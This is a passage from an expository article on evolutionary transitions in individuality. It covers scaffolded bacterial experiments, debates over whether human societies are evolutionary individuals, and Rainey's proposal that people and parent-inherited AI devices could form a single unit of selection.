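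In a parallel treatment, the researchers moved wrinkly cells at both steps and discarded the smooth ones. The lines improved again, but so did the cells, and the cells' better growth was enough to explain the lines' success. Lines improved at the expense of cell numbers only when they had to pass through both the wrinkly and smooth phases.

The researchers found a genetic switch in the most successful line. A fault in the line's DNA-repair gene, *mutS*, made copying errors common wherever the DNA letter G occurs several times in a row. The gene *wspR*, which controls the glue, has seven Gs in a row at a critical point. Gaining an eighth G disabled the gene and produced a smooth cell, and losing it again produced a wrinkly one. When the team repaired *mutS*, the line changed type more slowly and less reliably. The switch is a step towards endogenisation because the cells now reliably produced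 a change that had depended on rare accidents, though the researchers still supplied the vials and made the transfers.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues described the fitness of the lines as "decoupled" from that of the cells. The term is easy to misread because they measured cell fitness as the number of cells in a mat after six days. Over many generations, the cells of a surviving line leave more descendants than those of an extinct line, however small its mats are. Some of the same researchers later examined the limits of the decoupling metaphor in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022). The experiment is better evidence for a more modest claim, that selection among lines can favour a reliable life cycle even when it leaves fewer cells in the mat.

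Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, took the winning line through ten more generations, with the switch either working or disabled. They used standard vials and vials about twice as wide, in which mats collapse more easily. In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the wide vials, against 3 of 96 in the standard ones. Lines with a working switch died out less often in both kinds of vial. In the wide vials, all the lines without one would have died out by the third generation, but in the second a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, made switching reliable again. Every line alive at the end of that treatment descended from the one vial where this happened. Reversing the mutation removed most of the improvement.

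The lines with the easiest conditions, a working switch and standard vials, came to form less durable mats and change type less reliably. These lines seldom died, so there were few vacant places and little selection between lines. Doulcier and colleagues think that selection among the cells within each line eroded the traits that had made the lines successful. If they are right, a trait that serves a group can decay once groups stop competing, even while every group is still in its container.

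The switch is also crude compared with development in animals and plants, where cells with the same genes turn different ones on and off. The experiment was very unlikely to produce anything like that, because the researchers identified the two types by how their colonies looked on a plate. Doulcier and colleagues mention a revised protocol that selects the reproductive cells by whether they disperse. They say lines under that protocol can evolve to change phase by developmental control, but the study was still in preparation when they wrote.

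These mats all took the fraternal route, since each grew from a single type of cell. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that the smooth cells began as a mutant lineage within the group and became part of its life cycle. A person and an AI system can't produce one another by mutation, so communities of two separate kinds of organism are a closer comparison.

### Red and green communities

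Rainey's 2023 paper reports an experiment of this sort, which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell carried out. The experiment used two strains of *P. fluorescens* that were genetically identical except that one made a green fluorescent protein and the other a red one. An even mixture looks yellow. The strains were close relatives, unlike the partners in an egalitarian transition, but neither could turn into the other. A yellow community could therefore have yellow offspring only if it passed on both strains in similar numbers.

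The researchers put even mixtures into the central 60 wells of a 96-well plate. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities and discarded the other 30. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and used each sample to start a new community in a fresh well, so every new community had a single parent. They repeated the cycle 35 times over 70 days.

In one treatment, the researchers chose the 30 communities at random. Green cells grew faster than red ones and had taken over every community by the end. In the other treatment, the researchers chose the communities closest to an even balance of green and red, and mixed communities persisted through all 35 cycles.

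A hypothetical example shows how selection could hold off the faster strain. Suppose green cells leave 10% more descendants than red cells in each cycle. A balanced community would be 52.4% green after one cycle and, if nothing opposed the trend, 97% green after 35. But a sample of 100 cells from a balanced community rarely contains exactly 50 of each. The standard deviation is 5 cells, or five percentage points, about twice the shift that growth causes in one cycle. So, by chance, some new communities start with a smaller share of green than their parent had, and the researchers can keep choosing those.

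Biologists call this stochastic correction. The offspring don't have to resemble their parents very closely, because the researchers throw out the ones that don't. The process is wasteful, discarding half the communities in every cycle of this experiment, and it works only as long as someone keeps selecting.

The experiment is good evidence that rules imposed from outside can keep two separately reproducing kinds together when competition would otherwise eliminate one. It is much weaker evidence about how a partnership might become useful, because the strains differed only in colour and neither benefited from an even balance. The researchers chose an even balance as the goal because it was easy to measure.

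Rainey predicted that continued selection would endogenise the balance. Suppose only one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent, and then a mutant red cell appears whose interaction with green cells raises this to one in two. Communities with the mutant would lose far fewer offspring at each round of selection and would soon replace the rest. The cells might attach to each other, or one strain might even engulf the other. Rainey reported no such change in the red–green communities, and his prediction rests on theory.

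### A balance that restores itself

The theory comes from *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020). Experimenters had already bred whole communities of soil microbes for their effect on plant growth, and the communities had responded to selection. But the experimenters pooled the chosen communities before dividing the mixture into new ones, so it was unclear what an offspring community inherited from any one parent. Doulcier and colleagues wanted to know what heredity in a community could consist of.

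The model has 1,000 communities of red and blue cells, and the target colour is purple, an even mixture of the two. Each community starts with 15 cells from one parent community. The cells multiply and crowd one another, which raises their death rate. Mutations can change how fast a cell type grows and how strongly it crowds the other colour. At the end of each generation, the model replaces 200 communities with offspring of the survivors.

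When the model removed communities at random, purple ones vanished in fewer than ten generations, because red grew faster. When it removed the communities furthest from purple, most were far too red for the first few dozen generations, and only stochastic correction kept either colour from dying out. Then the cells' effects on one another began to evolve. By generation 7,000 the average community was purple, and by generation 9,000 communities that started with almost any mixture ended up close to an even mixture.

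A simplified version of the evolved state shows how. Let R and B be the numbers of red and blue cells, in units of 1,500. Each colour stops growing when crowding reaches a certain level:

red: 0.8R = 1

blue: 0.5R + 0.3B = 1

The first line gives R = 1.25. Substituting that into the second line gives B = 1.25, so both colours level off at 1,875 cells. Given enough time, a community that starts with 12 red cells and 3 blue ones reaches the same balance as one that starts with 3 red and 12 blue. Blue has no effect on red, while red limits blue just enough to make their final numbers equal. Originally, each colour crowded the other with a strength of 0.15.

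Doulcier and colleagues call this a developmental corrector, because a community "grows up" to resemble its parent even if it began with a different mixture. The cells inherit how they interact, and those interactions restore the parent's ratio without anything copying it directly.

The corrector evolves only if the cells have time to crowd each other. If communities start with too few cells or have too little time to grow, the outcome of each generation depends mostly on which colour grows faster. In another version of the model, the cells could not affect one another and only their growth rates could evolve. Red and blue then evolved the same growth rate, which removed the bias towards red. But chance still altered the mixture at every transfer, and nothing within the community restored it.

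The team then stopped selecting for colour to test how well the balance would hold. Communities with the original traits lost one colour in fewer than ten generations. Evolved communities stayed close to purple as long as no new mutations arose. With mutations, they stayed close to purple for more than 200 generations, although mutations would eventually destroy the corrector. In the model, the communities therefore took over one job of the scaffold, keeping the balance, but they still needed the containers to keep them apart and the transfers to reproduce.

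### After the scaffold

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) describes endogenisation as an "all-important but unresolved issue" and models when a trait that evolved under a scaffold would outlast it. In the model, cells live in patches of food, and each cell that feeds either divides or leaves for an empty patch.

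In the simplest version, every cell has a fixed chance of dividing. The best value depends on how much food a patch holds, so when the researchers changed the patches and then changed them back, the trait also reverted, and there was no endogenisation.

In a second version, cells respond to the presence of other cells. A perfectly coordinated cell divides when it is alone and leaves when it isn't, which makes the most of the food. In large patches, with 100 units of food, both coordinated and nearly independent behaviour are stable. Cells in between do worse than either, so selection can't carry a population from independence to coordination. In small patches, with 20 units, only coordination is stable. A population that spent long enough in small patches evolved coordination and kept it after returning to large ones, but one that returned too soon could revert.

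A temporary scaffold can therefore have a permanent effect, but only if the new behaviour is stable in the original environment and the scaffold lasts until the population would no longer revert without it. In this model, the patches never disappeared, because removing the scaffold meant only making them larger again. A perfectly coordinated group has no more than two cells at any moment, and the effect tends to vanish in models with large groups. By this paper's standard, the colour balance in the 2020 model is evolutionarily unstable, because new mutants would eventually undo it.

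### Partial individuals

Neither kind of laboratory group passes all five tests for a new evolutionary individual.

| Test | Red–green communities | Mats with a life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Yes, because the wells keep them apart | Yes, because the vials keep them apart |
| Reproduction with resemblance | Only through transfers and constant selection for colour | Through transfers, with help from the evolved switch |
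| Loss of independent reproduction | No, each strain can grow alone | No, both types of cell can grow alone |
| Conflict suppression | No, green still outgrows red within each well | In part, because each mat starts from one type of cell |
| Traits that serve the whole | None reported | The switch |

A scaffold can let a group meet the first two tests almost at once, and the red–green communities met them from the first cycle. This is why Rainey thinks that laws or customs could quickly turn people and their AI systems into joint units of selection. The third test is much harder to meet from outside. After 35 cycles of selection for yellow, a lone green cell in fresh broth could still found a thriving population without red cells.

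The mats evolved further because selection had more variation to act on. The mat researchers required only that a line survive, by any means, whereas the red–green researchers specified the exact result and removed whatever departed from it. In both experiments, people decided what counted as success, moved the cells and discarded the failures until the last day.

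## Human societies as a disputed earlier case

Some scholars argue that human societies are becoming evolutionary individuals, with people as their parts, although societies, unlike the bacterial communities, have no experimenter to reproduce them. The claim is a useful test of the theory because much of what holds a society together, such as its language, laws and trades, passes from person to person by learning. Any union between people and AI would also depend on inheritance outside the genes.

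Scholars who take the idea seriously disagree about whether such a transition finished long ago or is still under way. Carmel and colleagues called the field "still largely speculative".

### Twelve thousand years of growth

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) looked for signs of a transition in archaeological and historical evidence from the last 12,000 years. He used three measures that he and Ayelet Shavit had earlier found to change in similar ways as bodies and insect colonies evolved. Size is the number of members. Specialisation is the number of different jobs they do, which for people means occupations. Inseparability means that a member or small group cannot survive and reproduce in complete isolation from any society.

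For size, Carmel followed the largest polity of each period. A polity is any politically organised society, from a tribe to an empire.

| Time | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 15,000 years ago | Hunter-gatherer tribes | Hundreds | 2–4 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Natufian settlements in the Levant | A few thousand | No sign of an increase |
| From about 5,800 years ago | Uruk, in Mesopotamia | About 90,000, with its hinterland | More than 10 |
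| 5,100–3,900 years ago | Egypt | 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | More than 60 |
| About 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million | No figure |
| About 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Today | China for population, the United States for occupations | More than 1 billion | 5,412 |

The largest polity therefore grew about ten-million-fold. Its growth from thousands of people to millions took 1,300 years and ended about 4,500 years ago. The next thousandfold increase took 4,400 years.

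Inseparability is harder to trace, because Carmel has no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past. He inferred it from specialisation instead. A wolf or a chimpanzee can leave its group, find mates and start a new group that has nothing to do with the old one. Hunter-gatherers could occasionally do the same, because most members of a band had most of the skills it needed, but a few potters and clerks from Uruk had too narrow a range of skills. Carmel therefore treats every city-state, kingdom and nation since the first Mesopotamian cities as almost completely inseparable. People still left, but those who founded the Greek colonies around the Mediterranean, for example, stayed in contact with the cities they came from.

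Human societies do not fit the biological pattern of specialisation. In bodies and insect colonies, the first specialists are reproductive, such as germ cells or queens, and they appear in groups of only a few hundred members. Other specialists come much later. Human societies have thousands of occupations, but Carmel finds no reproductive specialisation even in a society of a billion.

Carmel also recorded only new highs in the size of the largest polity and deliberately ignored declines, so his graph does not show the collapse of empires. It also leaves out the other societies of each period, so nobody can tell from it whether societies pass the first two tests, on variation and reproduction. World population grew enormously over the same period, which would tend to enlarge the largest polity anyway. The number of occupations depends partly on how finely each list divides up work. Carmel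 accepts that each of his three trends could have come about without a transition.

He offers four predictions to test the idea further. As societies become more complex, they should control their members more, meet more of their members' basic needs, and win a larger share of conflicts with individuals. Climate should also have less effect on population size. Researchers could test some of these predictions by counting new regulations each year or studying the outcomes of court cases between states and individuals. But a rich country with a large civil service could fit all four predictions without ever having founded another country, so confirming them would do little to show that societies are evolutionary individuals.

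In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) asks for especially strong evidence for the prediction about control. If people come to believe that losing their autonomy is a natural result of social complexity, they may stop resisting it, which could help make the prediction come true. He cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were complex without the same degree of control from above.

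### Culture as a second system of inheritance

Carmel's figures show a trend but not what would drive people to form larger individuals. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) argue that the cause is culture taking over from genes as the main way people inherit adaptations, a shift that also moves selection from individuals to groups.

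The first part of the argument is about speed. People pass on their genes two or three decades after their own birth, but they can pass on a skill within seconds of learning it, and to people outside their family. In a later paper, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, use a standard equation from animal and plant breeding to make the comparison:

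ΔZ = h²S / G

ΔZ is the rate at which the average value of a trait changes, and h² is the share of the variation in the trait that is inherited. S is how far the individuals who pass the trait on differ from the average, and G is the time between generations. If h² and S are the same for both, a skill that people learn and then pass on one year later can change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait with a generation time of 25 years.

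The second part is about groups. Migration and intermarriage mix the genes of neighbouring peoples, but conformity and visible signs of membership can keep their cultures distinct. Selection could then act on the cultural differences between groups even if their genes were thoroughly mixed. Waring and Wood give this answer to biologists such as Stephen Stearns and Szathmáry, who doubt that human groups are stable enough for a genetic transition.

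Waring and Wood suggest two measures of how far the transition has gone. One is the share of people's traits that culture explains, compared with genes. The other is the share of the variation in people's fitness that lies between groups:

T = variance in fitness between groups / total variance in fitness

The second measure can be high even when no group reproduces. Suppose everyone in one country has one child and everyone in another has three. All the variation in family size lies between the countries, so T is at its maximum of 1, but neither country has produced a new country. This is only the first stage in Okasha's sequence, in which a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members.

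According to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring and Wood think that the transition is under way and accelerating but not complete, and that societies might become "superorganisms" only in the far future.

*Steps to individuality in biology and culture* (Davison and Michod, 2023) compares the evolution of multicellular green algae with the traditions of chimpanzees and of early humans who ate large animals. The human example comes from about 1.7 million years ago, when refined handaxes began to replace simpler stone tools.

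To eat a large animal, early humans had to find suitable stone, shape it into tools, obtain a carcass and butcher it. Davison and Michod treat each of these steps as a tradition that people learned from one another. The traditions depended on each other, since people had little reason to keep making butchery tools without carcasses to cut up. Some chimpanzees also combine traditions, using a strong tool to open a termite mound and a delicate one to fish out the insects, but each tradition can survive without the other.

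Davison and Michod measure a tradition's fitness by how long it lasts and how widely it spreads. A human tradition may have little fitness alone but contribute a great deal to the fitness of a whole set of traditions, even though no tradition specialises in reproduction. Davison and Michod conclude that people and their sets of traditions merged into a new "bio-cultural" individual.

This proposal resembles a union between people and AI more than the other proposals about human history do, because it joins people to traditions, which are not alive and which people copy. But genes and traditions are not inherited together, so no set of traditions is tied to a particular line of descent. Davison and Michod themselves point out that parents pass on their genes whatever traditions they follow, and that a child can learn toolmaking from a neighbour. They also acknowledge that the boundaries of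 these sets are unclear and that, as biologists, they may have misunderstood some of the anthropology. Nejad Kourki makes the more basic objection that a tradition resembles a trait of an individual more than it resembles an individual.

Andersson and Czárán (2023), in *The transition from animal to human culture*, suggest how whole groups could have had offspring. When a community splits, each part keeps the community's way of life, so its institutions multiply even if nobody imitates especially well. Nejad Kourki sees no obvious reason to think such groups reproduced, but splitting would be a form of reproduction. His doubts about the groups' boundaries are more persuasive. If the groups were small bands, people and ideas moved easily between them, and if they were much larger communities with a shared language, they were not organised enough to act as units.

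### McShea's comparison with cells and colonies

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) compares human societies with the products of established transitions. He gives reasons to doubt that people have made such a transition, but does not claim to prove that they have not.

He first questions whether societies are separate enough for selection to act on them. He counts something as an entity if its parts are strongly connected to one another and more weakly connected to anything outside. A group of friends at a party stops being an entity as they mix with the other guests. Unlike a liver cell, which belongs to one liver in one body, a person today usually belongs to a family, a workplace and a nation, and often to a profession or a religion, and these groups cut across one another.

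Division of labour among people is also weak by biological standards. A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, and members of many insect colonies have bodies suited to particular tasks for life, but people can change jobs. McShea cites Carl Simpson's research on thousands of social and colonial species, in which those with specialised reproducers generally had other specialists too. Corals have neither, while bryozoans, which are small colonial animals, have both. People divide their work but have no reproductive caste, so if they are becoming parts of a larger individual, they are doing so in an unusual order.

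McShea adds that almost any small group of people, chosen at random, could found a new society. This is hard to reconcile with Carmel's claim of nearly complete inseparability, though McShea and Carmel are partly discussing different things. A random group of city dwellers might lack the knowledge to rebuild their city's way of life, and some might not survive the attempt. They would still have the biological ability to raise children, so a loss of expertise is not enough to pass the third test.

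The parts of a larger individual also tend to become simpler, which McShea calls a complexity drain. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, cells in animals and plants have fewer internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms, and some worker insects have no ovaries. Human brains have probably shrunk over the past few thousand years, which might be a sign of the same process, but McShea does not consider this conclusive. The human body has lost nothing comparable to what cells lost when they became parts of bodies.

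These comparisons are weaker evidence against the idea of an unfinished transition, which McShea explicitly sets aside. Carmel could reply that reproductive castes and simpler bodies have not had time to evolve. That reply works less well against McShea's remaining argument, which concerns whether selection among societies is strong enough to take the transition much further.

### Persistence, growth and reproduction

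Selection can favour things that last longer, grow larger or leave more offspring. A clone of aspen trees, for example, can take over a hillside by growing faster than its neighbours, without producing any seeds. McShea accepts that societies undergo selection for persistence and growth. But he argues that only selection through reproduction is powerful enough to produce complex adaptations, because it can act on many variants at once.

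Suppose each new way of organising a society has a 1% chance of being an improvement. A society that has no offspring and tries one change per generation would need, on average, 100 generations to find an improvement. If it instead founded 100 daughter societies, each with a different change, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one improvement in the first generation. Daughters with an improvement could then found more societies than the others, and their daughters could build on it.

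Societies do sometimes have offspring. The Greek colonies that Carmel used to illustrate inseparability are one example, and McShea mentions the colonies that western states founded over the past few hundred years. But he thinks that most societies leave no offspring at all and that successful ones mainly spread. Waring and Wood's main historical example has the same problem. Early farming states expanded across most of the world even though the first generations of farmers had worse health and nutrition than before. This is good evidence that a group can succeed at its members' expense, but a state can expand without producing another state. (Firms, which can found other firms, may be better candidates for reproduction than nations.)

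McShea calls these judgements impressionistic because nobody has systematically measured how often societies reproduce, grow or die out. Nejad Kourki nevertheless considers the lack of reproduction the decisive objection. He argues that a unit of selection must reproduce, whereas societies persist and grow but generally do not reproduce as units. Growth can increase a plant's fitness because a larger plant often produces more seeds, but a larger society does not usually produce more societies.

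He also relies on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who compares the growth of a community to that of a tree, which does not become fitter simply by having more cells. Sterelny points out that hunter-gatherer communities had few competitors and new communities replaced old ones slowly. Yet people adapted quickly to new environments, so something other than selection among communities was probably responsible. Sterelny's alternatives include learning from both other people and direct experience, and inheriting surroundings that earlier generations had altered.

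Carmel's defence draws on the biologist Eva Jablonka. Biological transitions work through genetic change, so they require some units to die and others to reproduce, but societies can change simply because their members begin to behave differently. On this view, a society could become more integrated without having offspring, and the lack of a reproductive caste would be no objection, because cultural inheritance doesn't need one.

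Nejad Kourki answers that loosening the conditions in this way makes the theory too broad to be useful. Reproduction gives a unit fitness and explains how it could accumulate adaptations. Without that requirement, the theory could no longer be used to distinguish a new evolutionary individual from any other large and well-organised group.

Jablonka is surely right that societies can change without dying or reproducing. A government can copy a better tax system from its neighbour, for instance. But then the change is explained by what people learned and chose, and they may have chosen the system because it benefited them or their rulers. Selection among societies would give a reason to expect traits that serve the society as a whole, as the fifth test requires, but learning alone does not. Cultural inheritance can therefore explain how societies become more complex without showing that they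 are individuals. Nejad Kourki allows that human history may still contain major transitions that are not transitions in individuality.

### Why a human beehive is unlikely

Rainey is also sceptical about human societies, although he thinks a union between people and AI is within reach. He accepts that societies differ and that one can replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain. One population expands at the expense of another, but it does not produce new populations as a beehive produces daughter hives.

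He then considers whether a scaffold could make human groups reproduce. Suppose a government assigned everyone to a group, allowed people to have children only within their group and banned movement between groups. Any group that reached a certain size or achieved some other goal would have to split in two, and the new groups would replace those that had failed. These rules would create separate groups with offspring, as the wells did in the red–green experiment. But the groups would be genetically mixed both before and after a split, so daughter groups might not resemble their parent. Some outside authority would also have to keep enforcing the rules, and Rainey finds it hard to imagine how that could last.

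Rainey thinks such groups have almost no chance of taking over the job themselves. Their members would have to follow customs that put them at a disadvantage, while selection favoured individuals who broke them. Only a reproductive division of labour like that of bees would solve the problem, with one line of people having all the children and everyone else working to support them. He considers this "an infinitely remote possibility" and says the result would be "truly horrific" to people today.

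His concern about resemblance is mainly genetic, and it would carry less weight if daughter groups kept their parent group's language, laws and customs. Groups can also punish rule-breakers without any outside authority, and Davison and Michod note that modern societies have many laws and penalties for doing so. But such penalties leave nearly everyone able to have children whether or not the group succeeds, so people would remain the main reproducing units however orderly their societies became.

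### Dependence without offspring

People can become unable to live, or even to reproduce, without a system that has no offspring. The University of Maine's account mentions caesarean sections, which allow some women to have children when childbirth would once have killed them. A woman who needs a caesarean depends on a hospital to reproduce, and her daughter may need one too. But the daughter can use any competent hospital, and she does not inherit her mother's hospital or a descendant of it.

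People could come to depend on AI in the same way, perhaps so heavily that they could no longer grow food or raise children without it. They would then have lost their independence, but they would form a composite with AI only if particular combinations of people and AI systems produced new combinations that resembled the original ones.

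## Personal AI passed from parent to child

In 2023, Rainey proposed a direct way for combinations of people and AI to have offspring that resemble them. Everyone would have to carry an AI device, and parents would have to copy the contents of their devices to new ones for their children. Rainey argued that this rule would make each person and their device a single unit of selection, and that such a transition was "imminently realizable".

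### The copying rule

Rainey's proposal starts from the observation that mobile phone apps already influence what people believe, how they feel, how they look after their health and whom they choose as partners. Any of these could affect how many children a person has. Software that learns from its user would add to the effect, because two devices that were identical when new would give different advice after years with different people.

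People already form a Darwinian population. Devices vary but do not reproduce. The rule would give them offspring by providing each newborn with a new device, loaded with a copy of the algorithms that a parent's use has shaped. The child would then have genes from its parents and a device that resembles a parent's, and nothing would have to be put into sperm or eggs. Rainey points out that a loose version of this already happens when parents hand down phones with their apps and data still on them, or share their subscriptions.

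Suppose one woman's assistant has learned to remind her about medical checks, and another woman's has learned not to bother her. If the first woman stays healthier and has more children, more assistants in the next generation will give reminders. Selection has then acted on the woman and her assistant together, because the reminders would be useless to someone who ignored them.

The rule would keep people and devices together long enough for selection to act on the combination, as the wells and transfers did for the red and green bacteria. Rainey sees little difference in principle between this and the early stages of the complex cell. At first only the device would be fully dependent, since people can live and have children without one. He expects continued selection on the pairs to rapidly make people dependent too.

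He doesn't set out the biological steps, but the loss of mitochondrial genes suggests one possibility. If devices always warned people about spoiled food, mutations that weakened the sense of smell would do less harm and could build up until people needed the warnings.

The law would then be unnecessary, because children without a copied device would do badly and families that copied their devices would replace those that did not. This would be endogenisation, since the pairs would maintain the arrangement that the law first imposed. Rainey also suggests that advanced devices might one day determine how their own information is passed on.

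The word "rapidly" is the weakest part of the argument. Rainey reported no new interactions between the red and green strains after 35 cycles, and 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years. In the computer model, the average community needed 7,000 generations to reach the target colour, which would be 175,000 years for people. These figures don't carry over directly, because devices can adapt to their users within a lifetime. But human genes can't adapt that quickly, and humans are the partner that would have to lose its independence.

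### One parent or two

Rainey asks whether a child's device should receive its contents from one parent or both, and whether the choice should depend on the parent's sex. He takes mitochondria as a guide and concludes that copying from one parent would probably work best.

The reasoning about mitochondrial faults also applies to software. Suppose an assistant acquires a habit that leaves its user less time for raising children. The habit can spread despite this harm if children receive both parents' data and the habit always survives the merging, but it declines if children receive only their mother's data.

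Copying from one parent also preserves the differences among devices that selection needs, an advantage Rainey doesn't mention. If each child's device instead took the average of two unrelated parents' settings, the variance among devices would halve every generation. After five generations, only about 3% would remain, unless people's use of the devices kept creating new differences.

But software can also come from outside the family. Rainey says that people and their microbes would evolve as units if babies got microbes only from their mothers and picked up no others later. He sets no such condition for devices, although software moves between people much more easily than gut bacteria do. If users can copy a neighbour's settings, or a company can send new ones to everybody, a harmful habit can spread regardless of which parent's device the child receives.

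### Why not a hammer?

If a person and an AI device could become one individual, it might seem that a person and a hammer could too. Rainey accepts much of this objection. Hammers extend what people can do, their design changes over time in response to use, and a good one can affect its owner's chances of survival and reproduction. He agrees that combinations of people and other objects also deserve study.

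Rainey argues that a hammer barely responds to its user, while an AI device can learn from a person, respond at once and change what the person does next. Because the person and the device can keep adapting to each other, he expects dependence to develop much faster than with an ordinary tool.

This makes AI a better candidate only by degree, because none of the five tests requires a part to learn. If a law required parents to hand down hammers, the human-hammer pairs would fail mainly because hammers are much alike and their differences hardly affect how many children anyone has. Learning can create larger differences between devices, but it also makes those differences harder to inherit, because a device that adapts to a child becomes less like the parent's.

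### Interference with the copy

Rainey is most concerned about outsiders who might alter the information as it passes from parent to child. A government that can force everyone to carry a device and copy its contents can probably change those contents too, and a religious or cultural group might do the same to its members. In his worst case, such a group installs algorithms that steer people towards its own goals, and their children inherit the algorithms. He doubts that the information could ever be free of outside influence, given the state of AI when he wrote. According to *Symbiosis between humans and artificial intelligence?*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, he wants the public to be aware of the issue and engage with it.

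Such manipulation need not involve evolution. A government that put the same instructions on every device would change people's behaviour immediately, and it would also remove differences between devices that selection could have acted on. A sect that altered only its own members' devices would leave differences between its families and others. If the sect's instructions encouraged large families, those instructions could spread through births alone, which is much closer to the process Rainey describes.

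### Components that come from within

In 2023 Rainey classified the union of humans and AI as egalitarian, like the one that produced the complex cell. But both partners in the complex cell had once lived and reproduced independently, whereas people make AI. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* therefore proposes a separate name, "autogenic transition", for cases in which a lineage itself produces a new component and parents come to pass it reliably to their offspring. The lineage and the component together then form a new Darwinian population.

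Lineages often produce new components without any such result. When a cell duplicates a gene, for example, the spare copy can mutate and take on a new function. This may change the organism a great deal, but the new gene stays in the genome and passes to offspring with all the others, so there is still only one individual. Rainey makes much the same point about tools and language, which affect how people evolve but still depend on the people who use them.

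Transmissible cancers have the opposite outcome. Most cancers die with the animal they arose in, but in a few species tumour cells can move to another animal and grow there. Dogs pass on one such cancer by mating and Tasmanian devils another by biting, and others occur in bivalves such as clams and mussels. These cancers began as ordinary body cells that escaped the body's controls and became separate lineages, which accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection. A body can therefore give rise to a new Darwinian population without any merger, but this population harms its hosts and does not form a larger individual with them.

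An autogenic transition would require a new component that affects selection in its own right, unlike a duplicated gene, and reproduces with its host, unlike a transmissible cancer. Rainey's closest example is the smooth cells of the bacterial mats, but he counts that as a fraternal case. He gives no example of an organism that has merged in this way with an object it made.

It is debatable whether AI comes from within the human lineage in the same sense as a duplicated gene, which arises in the genome that will carry it, or a tumour, which arises in an animal's own body. A family's assistant comes from a company that trained it on the writing of many people, and the family's ancestors may have had no part in making it. The paper accepts that a component's origin matters less than whether the combination reproduces and has heredity. The new category is more useful as a warning that people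 could overlook a transition because one of the parts looked like an ordinary product.

The third test is the loss of independent reproduction. If the origin is autogenic, this test also depends entirely on whether people lose that ability, because an assistant that has never reproduced alone cannot lose it.

### Three routes to a composite

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* distinguishes three ways in which people and AI might come to form an evolutionary individual:

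1. **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain and update a system, which keeps its improvements and influences how people live. It changes which people selection favours, but has no offspring.
2. **AI that reproduces by itself.** AI systems form evolving lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people, as two species might.
3. **AI that children inherit.** Parents pass on AI systems that become part of how their children develop. This is the 2023 proposal in a more general form, since any stable custom could take the place of the law.

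Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. On the first route, combinations of people and AI have no offspring of their own. On the second, they could have offspring, but independent AI lineages might evolve interests that conflict with people's, so something would have to keep the partners aligned. On the third, once parents pass their AI to their children, every child's combination descends from a parent's. Rainey adds that the second and third routes could lead to much the same result, because an independent partner might become part of human inheritance over time.

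He also contrasts inherited AI with a beaver's dam, which may outlast its builders and benefit later generations. He regards a dam as part of the surroundings, whereas inherited AI would be part of the system that links parents to offspring. The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, since young beavers can inherit a dam too. The stronger difference is that under his rule each child would receive a new copy derived from a particular parent's device, so the devices' family trees would match those of their users.

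This route is the clearest candidate, but it is not necessarily likely. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology says the 2026 paper does not predict such a transition, which is more cautious than Rainey's wording in 2023. The institute also announced a November 2026 workshop on the topic in Plön, Germany, but no results from it appear to have been published by early December.

Other researchers took up related ideas that autumn. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a September working group, partly funded by Google, on whether the merging of organisms is a useful model for people and AI. The group plans to publish a position paper. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* announced an October meeting at Harvard on AI as a major evolutionary transition. These meetings show growing interest in the idea, but not that anyone has observed such a transition.

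### How much a child would inherit

Rainey's proposal depends on how closely a child's device resembles the parent's. The breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the effect of selection, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The application to devices here is only an illustration and does not come from Rainey:

R = bS

The equation applies to the part of a trait that the device carries, such as how often it reminds its user about medical checks. S is the difference between the average for parents' devices, counting each parent once per child, and the average for all devices. b is the share of that difference that the children's devices keep, and R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next.

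Suppose S is 0.5 standard deviations, which would be strong selection. The average changes by 0.4 standard deviations in one generation if b is 0.8, but by only 0.05 if b is 0.1. With equally strong selection in every generation, a change of one standard deviation would take 2.5 generations (roughly 60 years) in the first case and 20 generations (roughly 500 years) in the second.

Accurate copying alone does not make b high, because the child's use of the device changes its contents. Suppose a child receives a perfect copy at age five and becomes a parent at 27. Each year, use replaces a fixed share of the remaining inherited contents with material unrelated to the parent's. At 1% a year, about 80% of the inherited contents remain after 22 years, so b is about 0.8. At 10% a year, about 10% remain, so b is about 0.1.

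The ability to learn, which Rainey used to distinguish AI from hammers, therefore weakens heredity. A device that adapts quickly to a child soon retains little of what the parent passed on. It might still resemble the parent's device, because children resemble their parents. But a device that started blank would come to resemble the parent's just as closely, so copying would have added nothing to the resemblance.

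If every device runs the same model and a company updates them all at once, people with many children have the same devices as everyone else, so S in the equation is zero. R is then zero too, even if copying is perfect. Devices may still change a great deal over the years, but the company's updates cause that change, not selection among families.

### Assistants in 2026

Most people's assistants in 2026 are much closer to that last case than to Rainey's personal devices. Battelle (2025), in *Who Owns Your AI Identity?*, noted that the leading products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft run on the companies' servers. A phone connected to one of these products holds little of the assistant that a parent could copy.

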